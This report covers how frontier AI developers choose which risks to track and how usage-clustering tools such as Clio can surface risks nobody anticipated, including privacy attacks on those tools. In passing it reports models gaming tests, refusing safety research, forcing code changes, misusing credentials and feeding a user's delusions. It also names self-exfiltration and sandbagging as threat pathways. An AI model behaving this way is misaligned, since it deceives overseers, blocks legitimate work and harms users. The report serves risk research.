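# Finding Unforeseen AI Risks Through Usage Data and Automated Capability Discovery

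## How developers choose which AI risks to track

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, test each new model for dangerous abilities. They cannot test for everything, so each company keeps a list of the harms it considers worst, drawn up mostly by asking specialists what could go wrong. Researchers can also look for harms missing from the list by studying what people do with a model and how it responds.

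Developers list the risks they track in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. A tracked risk is a category of harm for which a framework sets thresholds or requires assessment. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, dates the first version of its framework to September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed within months. Both companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since added legal requirements, which the companies address in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) published its document on these requirements in May, it kept the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

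### The present lists

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four dangers: AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, AI that could sabotage the organisations relying on it, and AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in sensitive fields, above all AI research itself. OpenAI's equivalent, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which Fortune (2025) described as the possibility that models improve themselves and escape human control. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, along with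 automated AI research and models that might resist human control.

These companies build similar technology but track different risks. The clearest example is cybersecurity. OpenAI uses two danger levels, High and Critical, and in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) it placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's framework has no cybersecurity threshold, though the company studies AI-assisted attacks outside the framework. They also differ on manipulation. Google DeepMind tracks it, while OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would handle persuasion outside its framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

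Developers also change their lists of tracked risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

### What gets a risk onto the list

Anthropic explained how it chose which risks to track in an appendix to its February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first in a series assessing the danger from all its models together. It looks for risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds to what other technology already makes possible. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it sees a specific reason why AI would change the pattern. It also gives weight to threats that arrive with little warning.

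The first criterion rests on expected damage, the probability of each potential harm times its size, added up over all potential harms:

expected damage = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

In a hypothetical ranking by expected deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people counts as 1,000 deaths. It ranks above a harm that is certain to kill 100 people, although only the second will probably ever appear in records. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and at other times reasons informally about which threats would score high.

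According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI keeps a second list, called "Research Categories", for capabilities that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet all five criteria. This list includes autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

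Both sets of criteria are sensible ways to decide which risks to focus on, but both make developers less likely to track unforeseen ones. Checking risks against history disfavors harms without precedent. A harm cannot become a Tracked Category if nobody knows how to measure it. Harms that are both gradual and reversible are also excluded, however many people they affect.

### From an attacker to a test

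After choosing a risk, a developer writes a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, the steps that would lead to it, and how an AI model would contribute. Anthropic's February report contains a full example for known biological weapons.

In this scenario, an individual or small group with modest resources wants to commit mass murder. They would have to plan an attack and acquire, produce and release a dangerous pathogen, which most such people currently lack the skill to do. A capable AI model might raise a novice towards the level of an expert. The harm is a pandemic, with COVID-19's deaths and economic losses as the reference for its scale. Anthropic developed this scenario with the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The experts' reasoning also led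 Anthropic to leave nuclear and radiological weapons out of this analysis, although it used to group them with chemical and biological ones. They reasoned that difficulty getting materials holds back people trying to make these weapons more than lack of knowledge does.

Developers then design tests around the threat model. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13 points), or 2.53 times as high. The group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for its stronger protections. Opus 4 fell below it, and every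 participant still had critical failures, but Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

The trial leaves much uncertain even about its own subject. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how skilled real attackers are, that experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and that it can only test stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The trial also tested a written plan produced in two days, while a real project would take months in a laboratory.

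A more basic limit is that people can write a rubric only for a harm they have already imagined. The graders in this trial scored bioweapon plans, so their scores would have been the same even if the model also had a habit of feeding users' delusions or working around security restrictions to finish tasks. Better graders and more participants would only make the bioweapon results more precise.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. One reason it gave was that "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". Its staff then had more freedom in how they tested for each danger, but they still began from a list of dangers.

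People disagree about how far a list of risks can support an argument for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the second in the series, makes eight claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models, those acting against their developer's intentions, is low. One of the claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic names eight pathways to catastrophe, including poisoned training data for future models and a model that copies itself out of the company's control, and argues that each is unlikely or that its safeguards would probably contain the damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the list useful but rejected the inference. He drew a comparison with a held-out test set, the examples that researchers keep out of a model's training so that its score on them predicts its performance on new cases. Anthropic designed its defences with these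 eight pathways in mind, so their success against those pathways is weak evidence that they would work against one nobody thought of.

In February, Anthropic reported that the non-catastrophic problems it had seen in released models had generally also appeared in testing before release. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, tended to write code that passed a particular test without solving the underlying problem. The closest thing to a counterexample the company knew of was that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to take part in safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic missed this, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it, and the company learned of it before release. This record is encouraging but limited to problems that monitoring caught or users complained about. A harm that users did not notice would be missing from both the testing results and the problems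 seen after release.

### Starting from behaviour

A bottom-up method looks for patterns in observed behaviour without a list of hazards fixed in advance. Using real data is not enough to make a method bottom-up. At the time of its February report, Anthropic had a Claude model review a sample of its employees' coding sessions for misaligned actions. The model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Another model removed common false alarms, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. Although the sessions were real, the method was top-down because the reviewing model had instructions about what to catch.

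Bottom-up methods differ in the kind of evidence they yield. By observing real use, analysts can estimate how often something happens. The best-known tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which groups similar conversations into clusters. In replay experiments, researchers give a new model the openings of past conversations and watch how it continues. This shows how the model behaves in realistic situations before any customer has it, but no real user responds to what it says. Automated exploration involves no users. In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), one model invents tasks to find out what another can and cannot do. This can reveal an ability that nobody has asked for yet, but not whether anybody will. Case reports and incidents are the oldest and most concrete kind of evidence. Investigators can show that a harm happened and trace the steps that led to it, but they usually cannot say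 how many similar cases went unrecorded.

### Common harms and severe harms

Usage data is best for measuring prevalence, or how often a harm occurs, but developers write their frameworks mostly for severity, or how bad a harm is when it occurs. Anthropic, for example, reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms on the order of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It assigns child safety, political bias, self-harm and the encouragement of delusions to other teams and policies.

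Usage records are better suited to finding common harms than rare ones. If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the harm occurs once in a thousand conversations, a sample of a million will hold about 1,000 cases, enough to see who is affected and how. If an analyst finds no case in the million, she can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three per million, which still allows up to 3,000 cases on a service with a billion conversations. That would be acceptable for bad cooking advice but not for help with a pandemic weapon, where one success could be enough to cause catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the analyst would recognise every case in the sample.

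Anthropic had planned to check conversations after the fact for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, as part of its protection against biological weapons. By February 2026 it had given the measure less emphasis because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize".

Usage data can still provide evidence about severe harms by revealing milder versions of them. Anthropic's staff had seen Claude Opus 4.6, on rare occasions, try to force changes into the main copy of a codebase or use login credentials in ways the user had not intended. A model that sabotaged its developer might do similar things on a larger scale. However, Anthropic said its staff were less likely to investigate failures that were rarer and had "no clear path to catastrophe". An unforeseen risk would probably fit that description when it first appeared, because nobody would yet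 have worked out how it could lead to catastrophe.

### Three grades of "unforeseen"

People use "unforeseen" for quite different failures of foresight, and a method that catches one may not help with another. This report sorts these failures into three grades.

1. **Unforeseen by anyone.** No developer, researcher or critic had described the harm before the first case came to light.
2. **Foreseen by outsiders but untracked.** Somebody outside the company had described the harm, but the developer's framework had no threshold or required assessment for it. Cyberattacks have this status at Anthropic. OpenAI tracks them, and Mowshowitz called their absence from Anthropic's core threat models odd.
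3. **Tracked but expected in another form.** The harm belongs to a category on the list, but it arrives through a different actor, route or motive than the threat model describes. Anthropic's policy covers sabotage that an AI system commits "either deliberately or inadvertently". On Mowshowitz's reading, though, the threat model in the August report concentrates on intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes. He contrasts this with the failures at OpenAI that led up to the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where he saw mostly incidental damage.

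A harm's grade depends on the developer and the date. The same cyberattack could be second grade at Anthropic and third grade at OpenAI, or no surprise at OpenAI at all. The first grade is the hardest to establish because it requires searching everything people wrote beforehand, which is a lot of material. Anthropic counted more than 900 posts mentioning Claude in a single year on LessWrong, one forum for AI safety research. If nobody has done that search, it is safer to assume the second grade.

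## How Clio finds patterns in private conversations

Clio is a program that Anthropic built to study what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. Users tell Claude a great deal about their health, work and families, and they send millions of messages a day, more than any team could read. A language model summarises each conversation, and the program then groups similar summaries and shows analysts a short description of each group. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Clio* as a way to find "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks that nobody at the company had thought to look for. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that three outside research groups had run studies with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, though most of the research on it still uses the old name.

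### From one conversation to a map

Harriet Boyle, an invented user, owns a bakery with nine employees in a small Welsh town. She asks Claude to help her write to her landlord, whom she names, to dispute a rent increase. Her conversation ends up in a random sample of 100,000.

Clio starts by extracting facets, or attributes, of each conversation. Ordinary code can extract some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) reads the transcript and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants overall, which languages appear, or how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. For Harriet's conversation, the answers might be "to draft a letter disputing a rent increase for a shop", English and 1. Analysts can also have a model screen the sample first. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections to keep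 only conversations related to politics and voting.

Clio then uses a public embedding model to turn each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the summary's meaning. The numbers work like map coordinates, but in 768 dimensions instead of two. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions even if they share few words, so Harriet's summary would be close to "contest a higher lease payment for an office" and far from "fix a bug in a Python script".

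An algorithm called k-means divides the points into k groups. It begins with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and assigns all the points again, repeating these two steps until the groups settle. If x is the position of a summary and c(x) is the centre of its group, the algorithm tries to make this total as small as possible:

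total = ‖x₁ − c(x₁)‖² + ‖x₂ − c(x₂)‖² + ‖x₃ − c(x₃)‖² + …

Analysts choose the number of clusters, k, based on the size of the sample, and it can be in the thousands. With 100,000 conversations and k = 1,000, the average cluster holds 100 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues keep the values they use secret because people running coordinated abuse could use them to estimate how much they could do before their activity formed its own cluster.

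A larger model (originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet) names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. Harriet's cluster might be named "Draft letters disputing rent increases".

A thousand names are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It first splits them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude then proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent category and renames the parents to fit what they contain. The number of groups shrinks by the same ratio at each level. To go from 1,000 clusters to 10 top categories in three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 categories. Harriet's cluster could now sit under "Write letters about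 tenancy disputes" and, above that, "Help with legal and administrative tasks".

Analysts explore the result as a tree or a flat map with similar clusters close together. They can colour the map by another facet, such as language or level of concern, and see which clusters are growing. An analyst might notice that the number of letters about rent has doubled in a month without seeing Harriet's letter.

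Clio is a bottom-up method because nobody lists the clusters beforehand. But people do write the facet questions, and these determine which conversations count as similar. If the question is about the user's request, Clio may group a conversation in which Claude encourages a man's delusion about physics with conversations about physics homework. To separate them, an analyst would have to think of asking how Claude behaved.

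### Four layers of privacy protection

Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a business with 15 staff. Information that identifies Harriet's bakery would count. They instruct the small model to leave names, places and similar details out of its summaries, so Harriet and her landlord should become anonymous at the start. Clio then discards every cluster below the aggregation threshold, a minimum number of accounts and conversations. They also instruct the larger model to omit private details when it describes the remaining clusters. Finally, another model, the auditor, rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (contains no identifying details), and Clio removes those rated below 3.

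The auditor scores a description only on whether it could identify someone, however sensitive the subject. In one example from its instructions, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5 because it doesn't point to a particular person.

Of the four layers, the threshold costs the most for anyone looking for unforeseen risks. Suppose a run produces these four clusters:

| Invented cluster | Conversations | Accounts | At least 25 conversations and 20 accounts | At least 100 conversations and 50 accounts |
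|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix errors in website code | 4,200 | 2,900 | Shown | Shown |
| Draft letters disputing rent increases | 310 | 260 | Shown | Shown |
| Seek confirmation of a personal theory of physics | 60 | 35 | Shown | Removed |
| Write near-identical hotel reviews | 900 | 6 | Removed | Removed |

The stricter setting hides only 60 more conversations, about 1% of the total, but those are the ones someone worried about AI-fed delusions would want to see. Both settings hide the 900 hotel reviews because they all came from just six accounts, which is also why they look like organised abuse.

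Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured this effect on 3,000 synthetic conversations. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Mehta had planted identifying strings at random in the conversations, and because the lost clusters were small, about 93% of the strings were in the clusters that survived.

Anthropic now merges some undersized clusters instead of dropping them. This retains more conversations but can put unrelated activities under one description. Anthropic says in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that it will substantially raise its minimum numbers of users in future studies. That should protect users better but will make small new patterns harder to find.

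### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues had reviewers compare 200 real conversations with their summaries, and the reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The model did worst on long conversations about several topics, where it sometimes left out topics and tended to keep the most harmful one. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that in about 3% of them, the conversation did not clearly belong in its cluster.

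To test the whole pipeline, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. It fell to 84% in a second test, which used 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful or unethical topics. The researchers attributed the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the quality of the synthetic conversations.

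Sorting conversations into known topics is easier than discovering new ones. To get the 94% figure, the researchers gave Clio the correct list of 20 topics and measured how well it matched its own small clusters to them. When they had Clio generate the top categories as well, they compared the results with the true topics but did not calculate a score. Most categories made sense, though Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

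Synthetic data cannot show whether Clio would detect something nobody expected. People chose all the topics in advance, and each topic had nearly 1,000 conversations on average, while a new kind of harm might account for only 30 conversations in a million. Claude also wrote the conversations it later summarised, so its summaries may be more accurate for them than for those of real users, who write with slang, sarcasm and half-finished thoughts, and some of whom try to hide what they want.

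In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, and it rated every cluster description 4 or 5. It had earlier classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly. However, the researchers had made the failing examples by inserting fictional private details into clean descriptions, so they tested the auditor only on kinds of leak they had thought of.

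Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Of this, $45 pays for the small model to read and summarise the transcripts. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation. If the transcripts were ten times as long, as coding sessions might be, the total would be about $274 at the same prices.

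### Errors in the descriptions

When Anthropic opened the tool to outside researchers, it gave them a guide to the tool's errors. If a facet question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even when there is little evidence. In Anthropic's example, a question about users' attitudes to running might lead Claude to infer that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting still. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in all of them. Anthropic recommends always giving Claude the option of answering "nothing notable".

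Cluster names also tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic wrote the naming prompts to favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, which helps staff notice real problems but also produces false alarms. For example, Clio may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", and could easily give Harriet's cluster that name. The most worrying conversations in a cluster influence its name the most, so a typical conversation is usually milder than the name suggests.

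Two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters, and one topic can split into several clusters because the model words its summaries differently. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, cover more than one topic, but Clio gives each conversation one description and puts it in one cluster. Anthropic also warns that its 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. It had not validated Clio for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are the questions that matter most for many unforeseen harms.

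Researchers cannot easily catch these errors because the privacy rules stop them from reading the conversations. Anthropic had its outside partners test their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one question from a team at the University of Oxford because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

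For these reasons, Anthropic advises against using open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. A cluster can help an analyst notice an unforeseen harm, but to measure it she has to define it and count it separately with a classifier.

### Safety investigations

Clio's full privacy protections apply only to research and to general studies of how people use the product. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues run Clio without the aggregation thresholds or the cluster audit, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. These runs also cover some traffic from developers who build products on Claude. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* makes the same distinction. It says that employees cannot access raw conversations when they use Clio for research,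 but that results from a different version, used for safety, can be traced to accounts.

A safety run would show all four clusters in the table above, including the physics theories and the hotel reviews. Anthropic has used such runs to find networks of accounts producing spam, among other things. Safety runs are thus best suited to finding small, new patterns, but they have the weakest privacy protection, and outside researchers cannot use them.

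The civil-liberties objection is that a company able to sort millions of private conversations by subject, score them for concern and trace them to accounts could use the same system to find political dissidents. A government could demand the results, or later managers could loosen the rules. Some users may censor themselves even if nobody ever investigates them. Mehta warns that people may stop asking AI models about mental health crises, domestic violence or misconduct at work if they fear their questions could appear in published summaries. They would lose a source of help, and analysts would no longer see these problems in the conversations of some of the people most at risk.

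Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio could threaten privacy and civil liberties and that some users may find it invasive. They cite strict controls on who can see the results, limits on how much data Anthropic collects and how long it keeps it, and the absence of any feature for geographic analysis. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster. The researchers also argue that clustering tools were already widespread, so the choice was whether to use them responsibly and openly. Anthropic adds in its blog post *Clio* (2024) that the system has helped it find filters that wrongly flagged harmless conversations, so Clio can also reduce interference with users.

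These controls are sensible, but most are company policies that Anthropic could change. Experts in privacy and civil liberties whom the researchers consulted raised the question of government access. The paper mentions this concern but describes no safeguard aimed specifically at it.

### Differential privacy

Some newer systems offer a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what an analysis publishes. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that one of them, x, includes Harriet's conversation and the other, x′, does not. A randomised analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set of possible results E:

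Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including Harriet can make any published result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1, the limit is a factor of 2.7. With ε = 10, it is a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees very little.

Analysts usually meet this standard by adding random noise to numbers, so they might publish a count of 310 letters about rent as 307. Tamkin and colleagues don't offer this guarantee because Clio produces rich written descriptions, and adding noise to a sentence is much harder than adding it to a count. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of privacy protection and on tests of the final output.

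Google researchers found a way around this problem. In *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the model that writes the cluster descriptions never receives the conversations. The program groups the conversations using a form of k-means that adds noise while calculating the centres, then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each one from a list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone. A differentially private result stays differentially private under any further processing, so nothing the model writes in this last step can break the guarantee.

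Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio they wrote themselves, because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. Others have also published simplified versions, including one that runs on Google's Gemini. As Liu and colleagues tightened ε for clustering from 10 to 2, along with the setting for keywords, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%. The first step, from 10 to 8, cut the number of clusters by 11% but the topics covered by 36%.

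AI graders preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, since graders who scored the two systems separately gave both an average below 1.4 out of 5. Individual examples show Urania's loss of detail more clearly. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

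Such losses are serious for anyone looking for unforeseen risks. A word gets onto Urania's keyword list only if it comes from public data or appears in many conversations, so a new harm would probably have no keyword of its own until it was common. The privacy guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time, so a user with a hundred conversations has weaker protection than a user with one.

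The loss of detail matters less for broad questions about popular uses. Google used Urania in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) to analyse people's prompts for generating and editing images. *SHIP* (2026) proposes an alternative method and compares it with existing ones that give strict differential privacy, including a version of Urania with hierarchical clusters.

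### Tests for leaks

Researchers have also tested whether summaries like Clio's reveal identifying information. The strings that Mehta planted included email addresses and phone numbers. When the summaries quoted users directly, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. None leaked after Mehta added the 25-conversation minimum and a filter that removed identifying strings. We can't infer much about Clio from either result, because Clio's summaries paraphrase users instead of quoting them, and Mehta designed the filter to recognise strings like the planted ones.

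Liu and colleagues tried to tell from the summaries alone whether a dataset of about 100 synthetic conversations had included a particular sensitive one. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, this simple test scored 0.58 for the copy of Clio and 0.53 for Urania, so it revealed little in either case.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found much larger leaks by assuming a more active attacker, who knows a few facts about the target, can add conversations to the data and reads the published descriptions. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom and tried to learn the disease. With Claude models running the copy, the best attack identified the disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the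 known facts alone.

Larger datasets protected patients better. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when sure, the attack revealed the disease of 26% of patients in a dataset of 1,000 conversations and 2% in one of 100,000. Even in the larger dataset, all of its answers were correct, so the patients whose disease it revealed still suffered a serious breach of privacy.

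Across Claude and three other model families, the attack extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them a perfect score. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names and mentioned only common conditions. But age, gender and a symptom can identify a person when combined, even if each is harmless alone. Anthropic's own test, in which the auditor was 98% accurate, had not revealed this weakness.

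Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania at the very loose privacy setting of ε = 25. Depending on the model, 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the protection disappeared for one of the four model families.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but considers the attack impractical. It argues that an outsider would not know a study's question or dates until the study was over. It also argues that the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher taking part in a study, or someone who knows one, could learn the details in advance, and that malicious groups already run conversations with Claude on a very large scale.

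An outside audit left the dispute unresolved. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the cluster descriptions of its three partner studies. They could not identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description used similar wording to the project's. This is good evidence that people cannot identify users just by reading the published descriptions, but the specialists worked from finished descriptions, so they did not test what an attacker could do by planting conversations beforehand.

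In a blog post titled *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines criticised Anthropic for presenting Clio's design as inherently private without carefully describing the attackers it could withstand. He added that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because he believed Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. In August 2026 the company published an account of the attackers it considers. It also publicly released the clusters from the three partner studies, so this part of his reasoning no longer holds.

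## What studies of real usage have found

The first published findings from Clio came from safety investigations, in which staff can trace a cluster of conversations back to accounts. In late September 2024, Clio grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, since choosing keywords is ordinary marketing work. Tamkin and colleagues report that when staff examined the accounts, they found and removed an automated network producing spam to push web pages up the search results.

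Staff found two other kinds of abuse in the same way. Many accounts were using the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic bans such content but doesn't usually close an account over one violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Several other accounts with heavy traffic were reselling access to Claude without permission.

All these findings belong to the second grade of "unforeseen", harms that people had described but the framework did not track. Spam and resold accounts are old internet problems, and Anthropic's usage policy already banned all three activities, but staff did not know these particular networks existed. Clustering helped because the abuse was visible only as repetition across accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss. Clio also grouped some networks that had varied their wording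 enough to evade a search for matching text.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, and it analysed a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. Staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not name any harm that the tests before launch had missed, so there is no specific finding to evaluate.

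Before the 2024 US elections, people worried about mass disinformation and the impersonation of candidates or officials. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was routine campaigning that its policy prohibits, such as writing campaign material. This is another second-grade finding, and milder than people had feared. It is weak evidence that nothing worse happened, because Clio finds patterns across many conversations and could easily miss one skilled propagandist.

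### Errors in the safety filters

Anthropic also uses classifiers, models that flag conversations likely to break its rules. To check them, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was in a random sample, on a scale of 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means the ratings account for about half the variation in flag rates between clusters. Agreement on individual conversations could be lower, because averaging smooths out errors.

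The clusters where the two methods disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers flagged people asking for help with their own CVs, perhaps because CVs contain the kind of personal details that someone tracking another person would collect. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do.

Other clusters had high concern ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

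The 40% and 69% figures do not measure how many of these conversations produced banned material, because a cluster's name may not fit every conversation in it and Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed. The researchers also treated the concern ratings as correct, so the comparison could not reveal a harm that both the classifiers and Claude overlooked. Strictly, the translation gap is also second grade, because Anthropic's usage policy lists explicit content but its frontier safety framework does not track it. The gap resembles the third grade in that a listed harm arrived by an unexpected route.

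### Emotional use

In 2025, developers also published studies of possible harm to users themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers for emotional cues such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading the text.

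The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud, and especially on its heaviest users. If someone ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any day, the researchers followed them for the rest of the study. They looked closely at about 6,000 of these users who spoke mainly English. Most triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Most users' rates stayed level or fell over time, but a small group's rose.

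An average over all users would have hidden this small group. The method was still top-down, because the researchers chose the 25 cues in advance, based on published research and earlier testing. Emotional dependence was therefore a second-grade harm, one that outsiders had written about but that OpenAI's framework had no category for.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) was more reassuring. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed creative writing, and kept those in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play for themselves. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Claude pushed back on what users said or asked for in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Users' messages became slightly more positive on average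 over a conversation, and Anthropic was encouraged to see no clear negative spirals.

This finding was only partly reassuring. People often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language, which would raise the score even if they felt no better. The average could also rise even if a few users got much worse. More importantly, Anthropic had deliberately left delusions, conspiracy theories and extreme use for later research.

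A user's improving mood can even be part of the harm. In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Someone who believes he is saving the world may sound happy, so a measure of positive emotion might have missed the problem.

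### From a percentage to a number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The percentages in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, a total ChatGPT had passed according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

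| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

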